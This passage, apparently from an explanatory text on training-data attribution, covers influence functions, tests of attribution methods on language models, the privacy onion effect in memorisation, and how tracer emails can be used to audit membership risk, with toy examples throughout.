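Influence functions are an attempt to give each example a share anyway. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The influence of a training example *z* on the loss for a test item *q* is

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the Hessian of the average training loss, both at the finished weights. The formula follows from a picture of training as a balance. At the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of all the examples cancel out. Giving *z* slightly less weight upsets the balance, and the weights move in the direction H⁻¹∇L(*z*) to a new minimum. Multiplying that movement by ∇L(*q*) gives the change in the loss on *q*. Dividing by the number of examples, N, estimates the effect of removing *z* altogether.

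The same reasoning works for a model that predicts one number, w, and trains on the labels 1, 2 and 6 with squared-error loss. It learns their average, 3. H is 1, so the estimated change in w from removing a label y is (3 − y)/3.

| Label removed | Estimated change in w | True change in w |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.33 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 2 and 6 | −0.67 | −2 |

The errors are large because the dataset is tiny. If only a few labels out of thousands were removed, the estimates would closely match the actual effects. But in a dataset of any size, the estimates for individual labels add up to the estimate for those labels together, because the method replaces a curve with a straight line and so ignores interactions. For f = uv, a straight-line estimate assigns 0.2 to each label and leaves 0.04 of the 0.44 unassigned. The fact that the estimates add up is therefore no evidence that the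 labels' effects add up in the model.

The formula also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of neural networks. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the resulting mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the initial weights, while the formula describes a small move from the finished ones.
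- Practical versions add a damping term so that H can be inverted, which keeps the weights close to where they were.
- Training usually stops before the minimum, so part of the change after retraining comes from extra training.
- The straight-line approximation adds an error.
- Computers can only approximate H⁻¹ for a large network.

The first three caused most of the mismatch. The estimates did not agree well with the results of retraining from scratch for any of five image networks trained on handwritten digits, with correlations ranging from −0.55 to 0.45. Each correlation was calculated from only 20 removed examples, and a few extreme cases probably produced the −0.55, since the rank correlation for the same network was 0.01.

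Bae and colleagues defend influence functions by arguing that they instead estimate how the finished model would change if it had to do worse on one example while keeping its weights and its other predictions nearly the same. The estimates correlated with that change at 0.81 to 0.99. Such estimates can be enough for finding mislabelled examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) accepts this reading and treats influence as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer a different defence by showing that influence functions can arise as a limit of differentiating through a long training run, without assuming a single minimum.

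### Tests on language models

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked in *Under the Influence* whether the examples with high scores were related to the model's output. They trained two small language models, one with sentences that had a particular grammatical pattern and one with every such sentence they could find removed, and kept the test items that only the first model got right. Then they ranked training sentences by how much more each one favoured the correct test sentence than a wrong variant. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, while a plain keyword search scored 100%.

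For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, about two thirds of the top ten mentioned only one. Choosing these sentences may not always be a mistake. When the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both halves and retrained the models, the models still gave correct answers for more than half of the facts they had got right before, although the filter may have missed some wordings. Some wrong answers even became correct. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that, for example, Warsaw no longer competed with Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once the sentences about Warsaw were gone. A low score can therefore mean that the method chose the wrong sentences or that the model learned the fact from many parts of its training data.

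The strongest reply from defenders of attribution is *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). It fixes the initial weights and the order of the data, so that the same data always give the same model, and then computes the exact derivative of the model's output through every training step. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained, and compared the resulting losses with the method's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion weights. Earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on the language model.

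This is good evidence that the effects of small changes nearly add up within one run. The two-weight model behaves the same way, since the leftover 2*ab* shrinks faster than the separate effects as *a* and *b* get smaller. Dividing up a whole answer is harder, because it means accounting for all the data, not just 1%. Bae and colleagues found that the error of the straight-line approximation grew sharply as they removed more examples. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures respond too erratically to small changes in the data for the method to work without adjusting them.

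*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. In a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, this compounds to a factor of about 10⁵³ over the run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their rank correlation with the results of retraining was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. These figures are imprecise because each run used only 12 subsets, but they are far below the 0.86–0.99 that the method achieved over 100-step stretches in a larger model.

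Even the accurate scores applied only to the run they came from. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with other random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rankings were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns across kinds of data did carry over between runs. In every run, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks.

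Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers often confuse how an example affected a particular model, given the run that produced it, with how the example would affect models on average if someone reshuffled the data and trained again. A score can measure the first effect accurately and still be useless for estimating the second.

### The privacy onion effect

If a network stored each memory separately, removing some would leave the others unchanged. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), using the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They trained 200,000 small models on random halves of the data and measured how reliably a membership test could tell whether each image had been used in training. Then they removed the 5,000 images that were easiest to detect, most of them unusual or mislabelled, and repeated the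 procedure.

| Images tested | Share of training images detected, at a false alarm rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| all 50,000 | 1.5% |
| the other 45,000, with the 5,000 still in the data | 0.1% |
| the other 45,000, after removing the 5,000 | 0.6% |

Removing the most exposed images made the remaining ones about six times as easy to detect. Carlini and colleagues ruled out noise as the cause, because scores from two independent sets of 100,000 models correlated at 0.9998. They also ruled out the smaller dataset, because removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect. Finally, they tested whether the model had a fixed amount of room for odd images and the removal had freed some of it. Filling that room with 5,000 randomly labelled images from another collection did not restore the protection.

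The effect was local. For ten images that had become much easier to detect, removing just 25 related images produced more than half of the increase. This is probably because the model's answer depends much more on an unusual picture of a frog once a similar picture is removed from the data. Counterfactual memorisation therefore depends on the rest of the data as well as on the example itself, as the licence with many near-duplicates also showed.

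Borkar and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They removed the email addresses that GPT-2-XL had output, fine-tuned it again from the start, and got new addresses from the same 25,000 prompts. They needed four rounds before no more appeared. Five models retrained without any removal produced fewer new addresses, so random variation in training does not explain the result. The new addresses were already among the more probable ones in the original model, so a small change may have been enough to make the model generate them.

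Adding addresses also affected those already in the data. The researchers trained ten models on growing sets of addresses, and in 41 of 45 comparisons the model trained on more addresses revealed more of the addresses the two models shared. The largest increase was about 7.5-fold. Their significance test overstates the evidence because it treats the 45 comparisons as independent, although they all involve the same ten models. The direction of the effect agrees with the interference that Schwarzschild and colleagues found between canaries.

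### Do tracers represent ordinary data?

Inserting tracers at random makes it fair to compare planted tracers with left-out ones, but it does not make the tracers similar to real emails. Schwarzschild and colleagues say it is uncertain whether results from canaries apply to other training records, and recommend checking that a result holds under different designs before extending it.

Tracers can understate or overstate the risk to real records. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the 5,000 most exposed images were a tenth of the data but more than nine tenths of the images that the test detected. A tracer that resembles a typical record would reveal little about such outliers. A random code attached to an odd sentence may be an outlier, and so overstate the risk to a typical record. Because of the onion effect, a record that is safe today may also become exposed after other people have theirs deleted.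 An audit applies to the dataset the model was trained on, so the company should repeat it when the data change.

The email company can check how well its tracers represent its real data by running the same experiment on real emails. It could toss a coin for each of 1,000 ordinary emails to decide whether to include it in training, then run a membership test, which also works on emails without codes. If the test separates included from left-out emails about as well as it separates planted from left-out tracers, the tracers are a reasonable stand-in for real emails in that test. If it separates the tracers much better, their scores overstate the average risk to real emails. The comparison still gives little evidence about the rarest emails, since a random sample contains few of them.

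### Average effects and shares of an answer

An example's average effect can be measured even when contributions do not add up. In the two-weight model, suppose a separate coin toss decides whether to raise each label. Raising A's label adds 0.21 when B's label stays at 1 and 0.23 when B's label is also raised, so its average effect is 0.22. A researcher can estimate this by comparing runs with A's label raised to runs without, and does not have to decide how to divide the extra 0.02 between A and B.

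The same holds for groups of examples. Lee and colleagues removed whole kinds of arithmetic data from part of a training run, with three seeds for each. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so losing that format may partly explain the result. Removing them still had a clear average effect, even though the rankings of individual blocks did not transfer between runs.

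An average effect depends on what else is in the training data. Suppose Noel Adler's code appears in a staff directory and in an email, and either document is enough for the model to learn it.

| Documents in training | Does the model answer 2893? |
|---|---|
| directory and email | yes |
| directory only | yes |
| email only | yes |
| neither | no |

When both documents are present, removing only one changes nothing, but removing both removes the answer. The separate effects therefore add up to zero, even though the answer depends entirely on the two documents. The whole effect belongs to neither document alone, whereas in the two-weight model only a small remainder belonged to neither example.

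If the company repeated this with many employees and tossed a coin to decide whether to include each document, the email would make a difference only when the directory entry was missing, so its average effect would be 0.5. If 90% of the employees were in the directory, the average effect would be 0.1. Each figure is correct for its own dataset, but neither measures how much the email contributed to the answer in a model trained on both documents.

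If a random code appears in only one planted email, and models trained with that email give the code while models trained without it do no better than chance, the email was necessary for the answer. But the answer also depended on other text, from which the model learned English and the usual layout of a signature. If the model would complete a passage without training on it, a planted copy of that passage may have made no difference.

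This matters for proposals to pay authors according to how much their work contributed to a model's output. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that inaccurate influence scores could lead to unfair payments. Even with a perfectly accurate measure of the effect of removing one document, neither of the two people who wrote Adler's code would be paid. The model's weights contain no rule for dividing the payment, so the parties would have to choose one, such as an equal split.
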